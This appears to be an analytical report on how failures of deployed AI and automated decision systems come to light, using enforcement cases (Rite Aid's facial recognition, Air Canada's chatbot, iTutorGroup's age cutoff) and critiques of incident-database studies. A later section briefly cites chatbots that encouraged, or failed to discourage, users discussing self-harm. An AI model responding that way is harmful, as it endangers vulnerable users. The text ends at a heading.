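# What enforcement actions reveal about who catches AI failures

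## How a faulty AI system becomes a legal case

Shops, employers, lenders, landlords, benefits offices and carmakers use software to make decisions about people or to guide the decisions their staff make. Some of this software is artificial intelligence (AI) in the usual sense, a model that has learned patterns from data, and some just applies rules that a person wrote. Either kind can make mistakes, such as cutting off a benefit that someone is entitled to or identifying an innocent customer as a thief. A regulator may then investigate the organization, or the people affected may sue, and the resulting complaints, orders and rulings reveal much that the organization had kept private.

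Lawyers write those papers to settle who is responsible, but readers can also use them to work out how the failure was discovered, which the law mostly doesn't address. This helps governments and companies choose which ways of finding failures to build and pay for, because past cases are some evidence of which ones have worked.

### Systems, failures and the bodies that act

A deployed AI system is an AI or automated decision system in real use on people, whether it learned from data or follows written rules. The definition is deliberately broad because someone who loses benefits to a fixed formula is in much the same position as someone denied a loan by a trained model. Neither can see how the system works or how many others got the same answer.

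A failure is behaviour by an AI system that wrongs or endangers someone, breaks the law, or falls short of what its maker claimed. An enforcement action is a regulator's order, fine, settlement or formal investigation, or a lawsuit over a system's behaviour. These actions differ greatly in what they establish. A complaint contains allegations, which the company may dispute, and a settlement usually ends the matter without testing them. A finding exists only once a judge or an agency has ruled on the evidence.

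Several kinds of government body bring these actions. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an independent agency, polices unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. It uses the same general law against a faulty AI system as against a false advertisement. Civil rights agencies enforce laws against discrimination. In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission covers jobs and the Department of Housing and Urban Development covers housing. Some of these laws cover disparate impact, where a practice burdens a protected group more than others, whatever the intent. State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the US states, enforce state consumer and civil rights laws and can sue on behalf of residents.

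In Europe, national data protection authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, and can fine a company or order it to stop using people's data. Sector regulators look after one industry each. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for instance, can press a carmaker to recall a driving system. Private plaintiffs can also sue, alone or as a class, and a lawsuit gives them court disclosure, the duty of the parties to hand over records and answer questions. (US law calls this "discovery", which is a confusing name in this context, since the failure has usually come to light before anyone files suit.)

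### Notice, proof and action

To catch a failure, someone must see a sign of it (notice), someone must show what is wrong (proof), and someone with the power to stop it must do so (action). Proof here means evidence good enough to show an outsider what the system does wrong. This is a looser standard than proof in court, and it doesn't require a judge's ruling.

The same person can rarely notice a mistake, trace it to a faulty system, and stop that system. A shopper whom a guard wrongly accuses knows at once that there has been a mistake. But the shopper cannot tell whether one guard has poor eyesight or a system is making the same mistake hundreds of times a day, because finding out takes records from many stores. Whoever holds those records may lack the authority or the will to switch the system off. So different people may catch the failure at different stages.

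A discovery channel is the kind of person or institution through which a failure came to light. The main ones are:

- people harmed by the system, who complain to the company, to an authority or to a lawyer;
- journalists;
- outside researchers and auditors, an outside audit being a test of a system by people who neither built nor run it;
- regulators and courts that can demand records;
- the company itself, through tests before release, through internal monitoring (its own checks on the system once it is running) and through staff who speak up;
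- incident reports that the law requires, an incident report being a notice of a failure sent to an authority or a shared database.

The coding for each case follows the stages. It lists the earliest documented notice and the channel it came through, then who supplied the proof, then who forced a change in how the company used the system. "Documented" means a published source dates the notice, at least to the year. A later recollection can count, but it should be flagged, since people remember warnings more readily after a scandal. Two channels may share a stage. If no published source supports an entry, it is marked "unknown", even when the answer seems obvious.

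We ask for the earliest notice rather than the first one that had an effect, because counting from the first effective warning would leave out the time when somebody knew about the failure and nothing changed.

### The Rite Aid case

Rite Aid was an American drugstore chain with about 2,400 stores in 2020. Over some eight years it put facial recognition into about 200 of them, to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. On December 19, 2023 the FTC (2023) filed a complaint against the company in a federal court in Pennsylvania, along with a proposed settlement. No court has tried the allegations. Rite Aid said in a statement that it "fundamentally" disagreed with those about facial recognition, which concerned a "pilot program" in a limited number of stores. (Eight years and 200 stores is a long and large pilot.)

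According to the complaint, the system worked like this. Rite Aid built a database of at least tens of thousands of "persons of interest" from security camera stills, phone photos and the occasional news report. It trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and generally kept the pictures indefinitely. Cameras photographed everyone who came in, and software compared each face with the database and gave each comparison a confidence score. When the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, store staff got an alert on their phones. The alert usually showed both pictures and an instruction, but not the score, so employees generally couldn't tell a strong match from a marginal one. For most entries, the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

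The employees who got the alerts saw the errors first. Reuters investigated Rite Aid's programme in 2020, and Awesome Capital's *Rite Aid put facial recognition systems in hundreds of US stores* (2020) reproduces the article. Ten current and former security agents told Reuters that the early system, from a company called FaceFirst, regularly misidentified people. Agents and managers said the serious trouble began in 2013, when Rite Aid started expanding the system beyond a Los Angeles pilot. One source recalled 500 hits in an hour across the country when photos were blurry or at an odd angle. FaceFirst's chief executive, Peter Trepp, would not discuss Rite Aid, but said that the technology generally worked well whatever a person's skin tone and that the firm knew of no complaints. The firm may well have known of none, because shoppers who had never heard of FaceFirst were unlikely to complain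 to it.

Shoppers who were wrongly accused of theft often knew little about why. The FTC alleges that Rite Aid did not tell customers about its facial recognition system and instructed employees not to reveal it to customers or the media. Rite Aid told Reuters that it had put up signs, but reporters found none in more than a third of the stores they visited that had the cameras. In September 2016, a manager in Los Angeles ordered a customer named Tristan Jackson-Stankunas to leave because of a photo of someone who had allegedly stolen from another branch in 2013. Jackson-Stankunas looked at the photo and saw nothing in common with the man except that both were Black. A week later he complained to California's Department of Consumer Affairs, which replied that the matter was outside its authority and referred him to another state office. He decided to write a bad review on Yelp instead. The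 store had the system by then, but Reuters could not confirm that it had flagged him.

Other customers complained to Rite Aid. The FTC describes employees stopping and searching an 11-year-old girl over a false match, and her mother missing work because the girl was so upset. Several customers told the company they believed they had been racially profiled. That was a reasonable conclusion from what they could see, but an investigator following it up would have started with the employees and might never have examined the software.

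Under the coding rule, Rite Aid's staff are recorded as noticing the problem in 2013, with a flag that the date rests on recollection. The earliest known warning written down at the time is the complaint by Jackson-Stankunas. Using only written records from the time would change the entry to "people harmed, 2016", but that incident may not have involved the system at all, so the staff accounts seem the safer choice. The FTC's allegation that Rite Aid "quickly became aware" of false matches also supports this choice.

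Between October 2019 and July 2020, Reuters reporters visited all 75 Rite Aid stores in Manhattan and central Los Angeles and found the cameras in 33. The cameras were in 17 of 25 stores in poorer areas and 10 of 40 in wealthier areas. Rite Aid said that theft histories and crime data had driven the rollout. But Reuters also obtained a 2016 company spreadsheet that rated 20 Manhattan stores as equally at risk of loss. In 2020, the cameras were in two of the ten stores in areas where white residents were the largest group, and in eight of the other ten. This is strong evidence because the difference remains when the risk Rite Aid cited is held constant.

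Reuters had less evidence of the errors themselves. It had the agents' accounts, and one agent showed the reporters alerts in which the faces plainly didn't match. The reporters could not determine whether those wrong matches had led to confrontations with customers.

The FTC could close that gap because it can demand records. In cases about unfair or deceptive practices, it uses civil investigative demands, which can require documents, testimony and written answers to questions (FTC, 2025). The complaint draws on the system's alert logs from December 2019 to July 2020. Employees had marked thousands of alerts from that period as false. The FTC could also use the locations of alerts to find errors that nobody had marked. More than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had enrolled the suspect. More than 2,000 came so soon after a distant alert for the same suspect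 that one person could not plausibly have set off both.

Individual images caused much of the harm. One enrolled image set off over 900 alerts in five days across more than 130 Rite Aid stores, and in several instances employees asked customers to leave because of these alerts. Another, uploaded by a Bronx store in May 2020, produced over 1,000 alerts by July, more than 99 percent of them in or near Los Angeles. A guard in Los Angeles who saw one bad match would have had no reason to suspect that the same image was producing false alerts across the city. The pattern was visible only in the central log, and the FTC alleges that Rite Aid had no procedure for tracking it.

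"Thousands" is therefore a minimum. Employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of all alerts in those months, so nobody can calculate the true error rate. The log also covers only the later technology. Rite Aid's first system could not record outcomes, so there is no comparable count for the FaceFirst years. The later system was apparently the better one. Rite Aid began moving to a second vendor, DeepCam, in 2018, and staff found its product considerably more accurate, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Reuters findings.

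Errors alone do not make a legal case. Gizmodo noted at the time that no federal law governed the use of facial recognition, so the FTC had to rely on its general test for an unfair practice. Under that test, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC charged that Rite Aid had used the technology without taking reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The company allegedly never asked either vendor for accuracy tests, although the first vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. It told employees to check a match by calling out the person's name, but most entries in the database had no name. Employees once called the police on a Black woman after an alert matched her to a picture that they later described as "a white lady with blonde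 hair". Rite Aid investigated the incident but, the FTC alleges, did not change its policies. After the pilot, an internal presentation in favour of expansion had listed one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance".

That kind of evidence is in contracts, training materials and slides, most of which the people in the stores could not access. So the proof entry is "regulator" for the false matches and the company's neglect of them, and "journalists" for the placement of the cameras. If the case can have only one entry, it should be "regulator", because the FTC sued over the false matches.

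Independent assessors were also reviewing Rite Aid's security during these years, but nothing in the complaint indicates that they noticed the problem. Rite Aid had settled an earlier FTC case about data security in 2010, and the order required an outside professional to assess its security programme every two years. The order counted biometric records as personal information but did not require the assessors to check whether the face matching worked. The complaint cites assessments that Rite Aid had received by January 2020 and January 2022, and both contained warnings about how it vetted its vendors' security.

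Rite Aid acted before any regulator moved in public and shortly before the press published. Reuters had been questioning the company since February 2020, and the company had defended the technology. In July, Reuters sent over its findings. Rite Aid then said it had quit using the software, and later that it had turned off all the cameras. The article came out the following week, on July 28. *Rite Aid ‘left its customers facing humiliation,’ says FTC* (Meyer, 2023) credits the Reuters investigation with ending the programme, and the FTC alleges that Rite Aid stopped only once it learned that coverage was imminent. The company instead cited a new leadership team's review and a "larger industry conversation" about the technology, and IBM and Amazon had both pulled back from facial recognition to some degree that summer. Still, the action entry goes to journalists, because Rite Aid dropped the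 system after seeing what Reuters was about to print, and bad press was the one risk it had written down.

Reporters cannot stop a company from resuming facial recognition, though, and the FTC argued that Rite Aid still had the means and the incentive to do so. In December 2023, almost three and a half years after the cameras went off, the FTC announced a settlement that bans the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. If Rite Aid later runs any biometric system, the settlement requires it to tell people when it enrolls them and when it acts against them because of a match, and to answer their complaints in writing. Bedoya (2023), one of the three commissioners who voted for the case, adds in *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* that the company would also have to test the system every year in conditions close to those of actual use. If Rite Aid had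 done these things from 2012, shoppers would have known what to complain about and headquarters would have had error rates to review.

By then Rite Aid was in bankruptcy, so the settlement needed approval from two courts. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) reached the federal court's docket on February 26, 2024. The BL:UF's *The FTC Banned Rite Aid From Using Facial Recognition for Five Years* reports that the company liquidated completely less than two years into the five-year ban.

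### Cases with no known beginning

The complaint does not explain why the FTC began investigating Rite Aid. According to the company's statement, which also appears in The Record's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses*, the investigation began after the cameras were turned off, which means it also began after Reuters had sent its findings. The obvious guess is that someone at the agency read the Reuters article.

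Under the FTC's rules, an investigation can start from a request by the President, Congress or another agency, a referral from a court, a complaint from a member of the public, or the FTC's own initiative (*Inquiries; Investigations; Compulsory Processes*, 2024). *If the FTC comes to call* (Dissent, 2015), a blogger's republication of a post by Mark Eichorn of the FTC, gives a similar list for data security cases that includes news reports. But investigations are generally not public, and the FTC's policy is not to name a complainant whose identity isn't already known.

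The Rite Aid complaint describes frustrated employees and angry customers, but it includes no dates for the first of them and no indication of how word got out of the company. This does little harm to the coding, because Reuters had already reported the early warnings. Many cases have no such article, and when the complaint and the order are the only sources, the notice entry often has to be "unknown".

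The cases with no known beginning are probably not spread evenly across the channels. A news investigation leaves a dated article that anyone can find years later, while a customer's complaint goes into a government database under a confidentiality policy. Some of these cases will have begun with a person's complaint, so a count that drops them will overstate the role of journalists.

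## What the counts say and what they miss

Several research teams have counted hundreds of AI failures, mostly from three public collections. Editors and volunteers add cases to the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository. The third collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), groups news stories automatically. All three rely mainly on press coverage, so they probably miss failures that nobody wrote about.

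### Who brings failures to light

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues, 2025) covers 202 AIAAIC reports on privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024. Two researchers coded who first revealed each incident to the public. Victims and members of the public revealed 76 (38%), the media 49 (24%), police, courts and regulators 46 (23%), and researchers and fact checkers 22 (11%). Developers, organizations using the systems and holders of large datasets accounted for 13 combined (6%), and whistleblowers for three. Some incidents had several sources, and 14 reports named no source.

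"Victims and members of the public" includes both people whom a system harmed and social media users who spotted a fake video of somebody else. In 78 of the incidents, someone made fake content, impersonated a person or created sexual images without consent. The person in a fake picture usually knows it is fake, whereas a rejected loan applicant has much less evidence of a failure. The 38% therefore shouldn't be applied to lending or hiring.

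The coding also records who made a failure public, which can happen long after someone first notices it. Under this rule, Rite Aid would be counted as a media discovery in 2020, although its security staff recalled false matches from 2013.

Other counts also show companies catching a small share of failures. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) narrowed 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database to 480 by keeping incidents from 2020 to 2026 and removing scams, deliberate misuse, copyright disputes and similar cases. Internal monitoring detected 24 of the 480 (5%). Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits accounted for the other 456.

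In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged all three collections into 9,001 incidents and compared 1,901 of them with the US securities filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of these specific incidents. The filings only have to cover what a reasonable investor would consider important, which makes the low figure less damning. The companies had mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media.

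### Does internal monitoring make companies comply?

Mumtaz and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that monitoring is probably the best place for a company to start. They scored each incident against several sets of rules, including Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. They rated 87.5% of the incidents that internal monitoring had detected as at least partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the rest.

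It may well be, but this comparison is poor evidence for it. The paper scored compliance with Article 72 partly by how the incident was detected and partly by whether the reports contained words related to monitoring. An incident caught by a company's monitoring so counted as showing compliance partly because monitoring had caught it. Some gap would have appeared even if monitoring made no difference to anything else the company did. The paper reports that the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, which is true but doesn't correct for how compliance was scored.

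The paper also points to a similar gap under a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where 95.8% of internally detected incidents scored well, compared with 58.1% of the others. But monitoring is part of that score too. A fairer test would use an outcome that doesn't depend on how the failure was detected, such as how quickly the company withdrew the system.

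Two smaller problems affect the percentages. The internal group is tiny, so 87.5% is 21 incidents. And the study scored compliance by an automated search of incident reports, mostly news stories, whose writers seldom describe a company's monitoring. When the authors find that 77.1% of incidents show no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires, some of those companies may have had plenty of it. (Others had no such duty at the time, because the EU only adopted the act in 2024.)

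The authors warn that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general, and that the database probably misses failures that companies find and fix in private. The second warning also applies to their 5% figure.

### Who investigates and who acts

The largest count of the later stages of catching a failure comes from *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025), which used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to classify what people and organizations had done after each of 1,060 AIAAIC incidents. On a sample of 200, the model matched human coders 87% of the time on the action and 79% of the time on who had taken it.

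Someone investigated 357 of the incidents. Regulators and other government bodies investigated 220, the media 77 and AI companies 72. Legal action began in 176 incidents. Affected users brought it in 84, advocacy groups in 44, affected people who had not used the system in 27, and regulators in only 23. About a fifth of the actor labels are wrong, so the difference between the media and the companies is too small to be meaningful, but the regulators' lead in investigations is probably real. The counts also include a company's investigation only if someone made it public.

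Companies made 109 of the 112 design changes and 39 of the 47 permanent withdrawals, but these counts don't show who pushed them to act. Xiao and colleagues list the FTC's five-year ban on Rite Aid among the penalties, and *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) uses the same ban as an example of a regulator ending a system. However, the cameras had already been off for more than three years when the ban came, and the best evidence suggests that Reuters prompted the shutdown.

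Johnson and colleagues otherwise have the better method for this question, because they reconstructed the order of events from news articles, court papers and other public documents. They studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, 16 of them outside the United States. Organizations had abandoned 24 of the systems by the time of writing. Some campaigns began when people discovered that a system was doing harm, and others when they discovered that it existed. Pittsburgh, for example, had tested predictive policing for over a year before a public report revealed it.

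Consumer products were abandoned sooner than systems that organizations used on people who might not know about them. A chatbot user can see that the advice is bad and post a screenshot, but a resident rated by a police algorithm may never find out. Owners dropped most of the abandoned systems by choice, usually under criticism. Decisions that a court or an agency had to force took much longer, often years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home care had been cut by a formula spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on experts to get a settlement.

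The figure of 24 out of 40 can't be read as a 60% success rate for campaigns because of how the authors chose the cases. They picked cases from different fields that had enough public material for a timeline, and stopped when new cases taught them nothing new. Campaigns that failed early were unlikely to be selected, as were systems that a company dropped before anyone complained.

Court records have different gaps. *Visible to the Court* (Yu, Hutson and colleagues, 2026) covers 559 US federal court opinions from 2006 to April 2026 in which AI mattered to the dispute. In 217 of them, AI was used in the litigation itself, typically because someone had filed a document written by a chatbot. The other 342 included 135 about intellectual property, 86 about consumer protection and 43 about data protection. Only 22 of the 342, about 6%, concerned discrimination or bias. In the AI Incident Database,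 147 incidents, about 15%, fell under discrimination and unequal performance.

Yu and colleagues argue that court cases involve the harms that existing laws cover, which aren't necessarily the most common ones. A publisher whose books went into a training set can sue under copyright law and probably has a lawyer, while a job applicant may have neither a clear claim nor proof that software was involved. Some cases end over jurisdiction or an arbitration clause before a judge considers what the system did.

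Part of the gap may come from the search, though. It covered opinions with terms such as "artificial intelligence" in the first ten pages, and the paper acknowledges that this can miss cases about an "algorithm" or an "automated decision system", which are natural terms for a dispute over a benefits formula. Counting opinions also leaves out disputes that no judge wrote about, including the many lawsuits that settle first.

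### How failures drop out of the record

Most of these problems are forms of the selection effect, the distortion that arises when only some failures are recorded. The effect is especially strong for failures that companies catch themselves. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) explains that companies usually record engineering fixes, retraining and changes to monitoring in unpublished internal documents. If a company finds a fault in testing and fixes it the next day, no database will list it.

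A short formula shows how much this can matter. Let *p* be the true share of caught failures that companies catch internally. Let *a* be the chance that an internal catch enters the public record, and *b* the chance that an external catch does. Then the internal share that a researcher will find in the record is:

P(internal | recorded) = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Suppose that in a year companies catch 800 failures and outsiders catch 200, so companies catch 80% of the total (p = 0.8). If 0.5% of the companies' catches become public (a = 0.005) and 10% of the outsiders' do (b = 0.1), the public record holds four failures caught by companies and 20 caught by outsiders. A researcher who codes all 24 perfectly will report that companies caught 17% of failures, when they actually caught 80%.

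The formula also works backwards from the 5% that Mumtaz and colleagues found. If internal and external catches are equally likely to become public, companies actually catch 5%. If external catches are ten times as likely to become public, companies catch 34%. At 19 times they catch half, and at 100 times they catch 84%. We can't determine which of these is right from the incident databases, because they contain no information about the failures that stayed private.

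The ratio is surely well above one, because a company has good reasons to keep quiet about a fault it has fixed, while an outsider often needs publicity to get a fault fixed at all. The ratio can also change when companies disclose more. If developers start publishing their own incidents, as some did with their AI agents in 2026, the internal share in the databases will rise even if they catch no more faults than before.

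*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) analyzed a cloud provider's own incident log. Humans, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, and automated monitors reported the rest. For the provider's other services, the human share was 13.7%. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors had been adapted from tools for other kinds of software. Users often had to report invalid model output themselves.

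If companies caught 61.7% of AI failures in general, failures caught externally would have to be about 31 times as likely to become public as those caught internally for the public record to show only 5% caught internally. That is plausible, but many of the faults in a cloud log are ones that software can recognize, such as a service that stops responding. No alarm goes off when a system cuts the wrong person's benefits, so companies probably caught a smaller share of the failures in this report.

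Some detections are also hard to classify as internal or external. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how a user who reports a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which lets the company find the matching activity logs. A study that records only one detector per incident would have to omit either the user who reported the problem or the company whose logs could confirm it.

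Selection also affects comparisons between outside channels, but the direction of the bias is easier to tell here. Journalists publish most of the failures they can establish, and the databases draw on what journalists publish. A customer's complaint gets in only if a reporter, court or regulator takes it up, or if it draws enough attention online. Even so, Hadan and colleagues found 76 incidents revealed by victims and the public, compared with 49 revealed by the media. Correcting for selection would widen that gap, so this is one of the more reliable results, at least for the kinds of incident they studied.

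### Rising counts and slow harms

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw incident count combines how readily people report failures, how much people use the systems, and how often a given use causes harm. A growing database therefore doesn't by itself show that AI is getting more dangerous.

Their worked example concerns conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage these. They estimated the real number of such conversations from OpenAI's published figures, the number of people using ChatGPT and its market share, and got about 2.4 million for 2024 and 4 million for 2025. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

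The total number of conversations in which users sought this kind of support rose faster, from about 4 million to 12 million. So the estimated failure rate fell from 60% to 33%, even though more people received a bad response in 2025 and the number of database entries rose sixfold.

These estimates are rough. They assume that people use every chatbot much as they use ChatGPT, and the paper's own model gives only a 59% probability to the conclusion that use grew while the failure rate fell. Even if the estimates are ten times too high, the database contains a tiny fraction of the cases. The estimates depend most on OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI could count those conversations because it holds them, and an outside researcher could not have worked out the number from news stories.

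Some failures are missing from the counts because they don't look like incidents. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, both of which define an incident as a single event. Harm that builds up over months or years, as when a screening tool rejects slightly too many older applicants every week, is unlikely to appear in either. Mengesha and colleagues similarly argue that news-based databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English.

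Li and colleagues also found that most of the incidents harmed someone other than the person using the system. These incidents are harder to notice because the person harmed may not know which system was involved, or that one was involved at all.

### Estimating the failures nobody recorded

The selection formula covers only failures that someone caught. Statisticians can estimate how many went unrecorded using capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. It takes two separately made lists of failures and bases the estimate on how much they overlap.

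Suppose a regulator's complaint file contains 20 failures, outside auditors find 12, and six are on both lists. The file then contains half of the failures the auditors found. If it also contains about half of the failures they missed, its 20 failures are about half of the total, which is therefore about 40. In general, the estimate is the product of the two lists' lengths divided by the number of failures on both, here 20 × 12 / 6 = 40. Together the lists contain 26 different failures, so about 14 are on neither.

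The estimate comes out too low when one list draws on the other. Say the auditors read the complaint file and add six more of its cases to their own list. Their list now has 18 failures, 12 of which are also in the complaint file, so the estimate falls to 30, although the actual number of failures hasn't changed. If the auditors copied in the whole file, the estimate would be 26, and there would seem to be no hidden failures.

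The AI databases have this problem because their editors draw on many of the same news stories. Hadan and colleagues compared the three collections and found that AIAAIC already included most of the incidents in the other two. That could mean AIAAIC is nearly complete, but it could equally mean that all three miss the same incidents. The overlap also depends heavily on definitions. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged the collections in September 2026, 6,129 of the 9,001 incidents came only from the OECD's monitor, which gathers news automatically.

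Two lists can also overlap too little if they draw on different people, which makes the estimate too high. For example, someone who complains to a regulator in confidence may be the sort of person who would never call a newspaper. A worse problem is that some failures have almost no chance of appearing on any list, such as the rejection of a job applicant who never learns that software scored the application. Both lists miss these for the same reason, which makes the estimate too low. For AI failures, copying between lists and unseen failures seem to be the bigger problems, so a capture–recapture estimate is best treated as a minimum.

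### What researchers learned from corporate fraud

Researchers have studied the detection of corporate fraud for longer, and their results are a useful comparison. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined the reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that detection depended on many kinds of people and organisations. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a larger part than investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose job it more obviously was. Access to information helped explain the pattern, and so did money, since employees were more willing to come forward when the law offered a reward.

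For its *Occupational Fraud 2024* survey, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asked investigators about cases they had worked on, including ones that never became public. Tips uncovered 43% of the 1,921 cases, and more than half of the tips came from employees. External audits uncovered 3%. Journalists were not among the main sources of detection, though they play a large role in the public cases.

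The two studies' results differ partly because of selection and partly because the studies cover different frauds. The survey covers people who defraud their own employers, and employers generally want to catch them. A company whose faulty AI system saves it money has less reason to look for the fault. The high share of internal tips in the survey therefore probably overstates their role in catching AI failures, though it does suggest that employees know a good deal that never reaches a public database.

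Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated how many corporate frauds go undetected. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), they studied the former clients of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. These companies suddenly faced much closer scrutiny, so frauds that had already begun were more likely to come out. By comparing them with other companies, they estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. The true share may be even lower, because the extra scrutiny will have missed some frauds too.

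Nobody has a comparable figure for AI failures. Getting one would take an event that made outsiders examine some organizations' systems much more closely than others', for reasons unrelated to how well the systems worked. The closest example so far is a pair of official reviews of the same New York employers, a much smaller test than the one Arthur Andersen's collapse provided.

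## People harmed by the system

Someone who gets a wrong answer, a rejection or a low credit limit needs something to compare it with, such as the company's written policy or another person's result, to show that the system has failed. They also have to show the comparison to someone who can act on it. Their success depends largely on how easy the comparison is to make.

### A wrong answer on the screen

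Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people who have lost a close relative. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply was wrong, and it linked to another page on the site that ruled out claims after travel.

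Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, applied for the refund within a week, and in February 2023 sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. A representative admitted the reply contained "misleading words" and said Air Canada had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund, so Moffatt took the dispute to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia without a lawyer.

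In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal found on the evidence that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told people. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

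Moffatt didn't have to explain how the chatbot worked, and Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about it. Anyone could compare the screenshot with the policy page and see the contradiction. Without the screenshot, the only record of the conversation would presumably have been the airline's.

The tribunal ruled on one customer's loss and ordered no change to the chatbot. It did not report how many other customers got the same answer. The case is coded with people harmed as the source of both the notice and the proof. The action entry is "unknown" because the only sign of any change is the airline's remark that it had noted the issue.

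### Applying twice

A woman over 55 applied to iTutorGroup, which hired English tutors for students in China, and its software rejected her at once. About a day later, according to Legal Dive, she sent in the same application with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. She had no policy page to cite, so she made her own comparison, which was a good one because only the birth date had changed.

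She complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which tried to reach an agreement with the company and then sued it in May 2022. The agency alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed the software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that more than 200 applicants had been rejected as a result. The company denied the allegations and settled. A court approved the settlement in September 2023, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*. The company paid $365,000, or less than $1,825 per applicant, and agreed not to ask for a birth date before offering someone a job.

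By then the company had stopped hiring tutors in the United States. If it starts again, it must interview the applicants it allegedly rejected for their age, and the EEOC (2025) will monitor it for at least five years either way. The notice entry is "people harmed". The proof entry lists two channels because the applicant exposed the rule and the EEOC extended the case to 200 other people.

Her test worked well because the system was crude. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) points out that many commentators called this the EEOC's first case about AI discrimination in hiring, although the software only asked for a birth date and applied a cutoff. A fixed cutoff gives the same result every time, so a single pair of applications can expose it. A trained model that ranks people against whoever else has applied might reject the first application and accept the second for reasons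 unrelated to age. And an applicant can easily change a birth date on a form, but may not know which parts of a résumé suggest their race.

### What a rejection tells one applicant

Suppose that employers using a screening tool select 12% of applicants from one group and 8% from another. An applicant from the second group suspects that her chance of being selected is 8% rather than 12%. She has a 92% chance of rejection if she is right and an 88% chance if she is wrong, so each rejection multiplies the odds in favour of her suspicion by only 0.92/0.88, or about 1.045.

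If she starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely, and wants odds of 20 to 1, she needs *n* straight rejections, where:

(0.92 / 0.88)ⁿ ≥ 20, so n ≥ ln 20 / ln(0.92 / 0.88) ≈ 67.4

That is 68 rejections in a row. A single offer would offset the evidence from about nine of them. Even if the true chance of an offer is 8% per application, only about one in 290 people who send 68 applications will be rejected every time. Nearly everyone the tool disadvantages will therefore get an offer, or give up, before collecting this much evidence.

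The calculation also assumes that nothing else differs between applicants. Her chance might be 8% because her experience is a little thin or because she applies for popular jobs. In that case she would be right to conclude from 68 rejections that her chances are low, but she still wouldn't know why.

Sending matched pairs of applications, as the iTutorGroup applicant did, wouldn't help much here. If the two decisions are independent, both applications will fail about 81% of the time. In another 7% of pairs, only the application from the disadvantaged group will succeed.

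Someone with everyone's records can see the difference almost immediately. Among 1,000 applicants from each group, the employers will typically select about 120 from the first and 80 from the second. The second group's selection rate is two thirds of the first's, which counts as substantially different under the four-fifths rule, a guideline that sets the threshold at 80%. If the tool treated both groups alike, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 300 times.

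The rule can mislead when the numbers are small. With 100 applicants from each group, selecting 12 from one and 8 from the other would also fail the rule, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) note in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* that the EEOC describes the rule as "merely a rule of thumb". Courts generally also look for statistical significance and for evidence that the practice in question caused the gap.

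### More than 100 rejections

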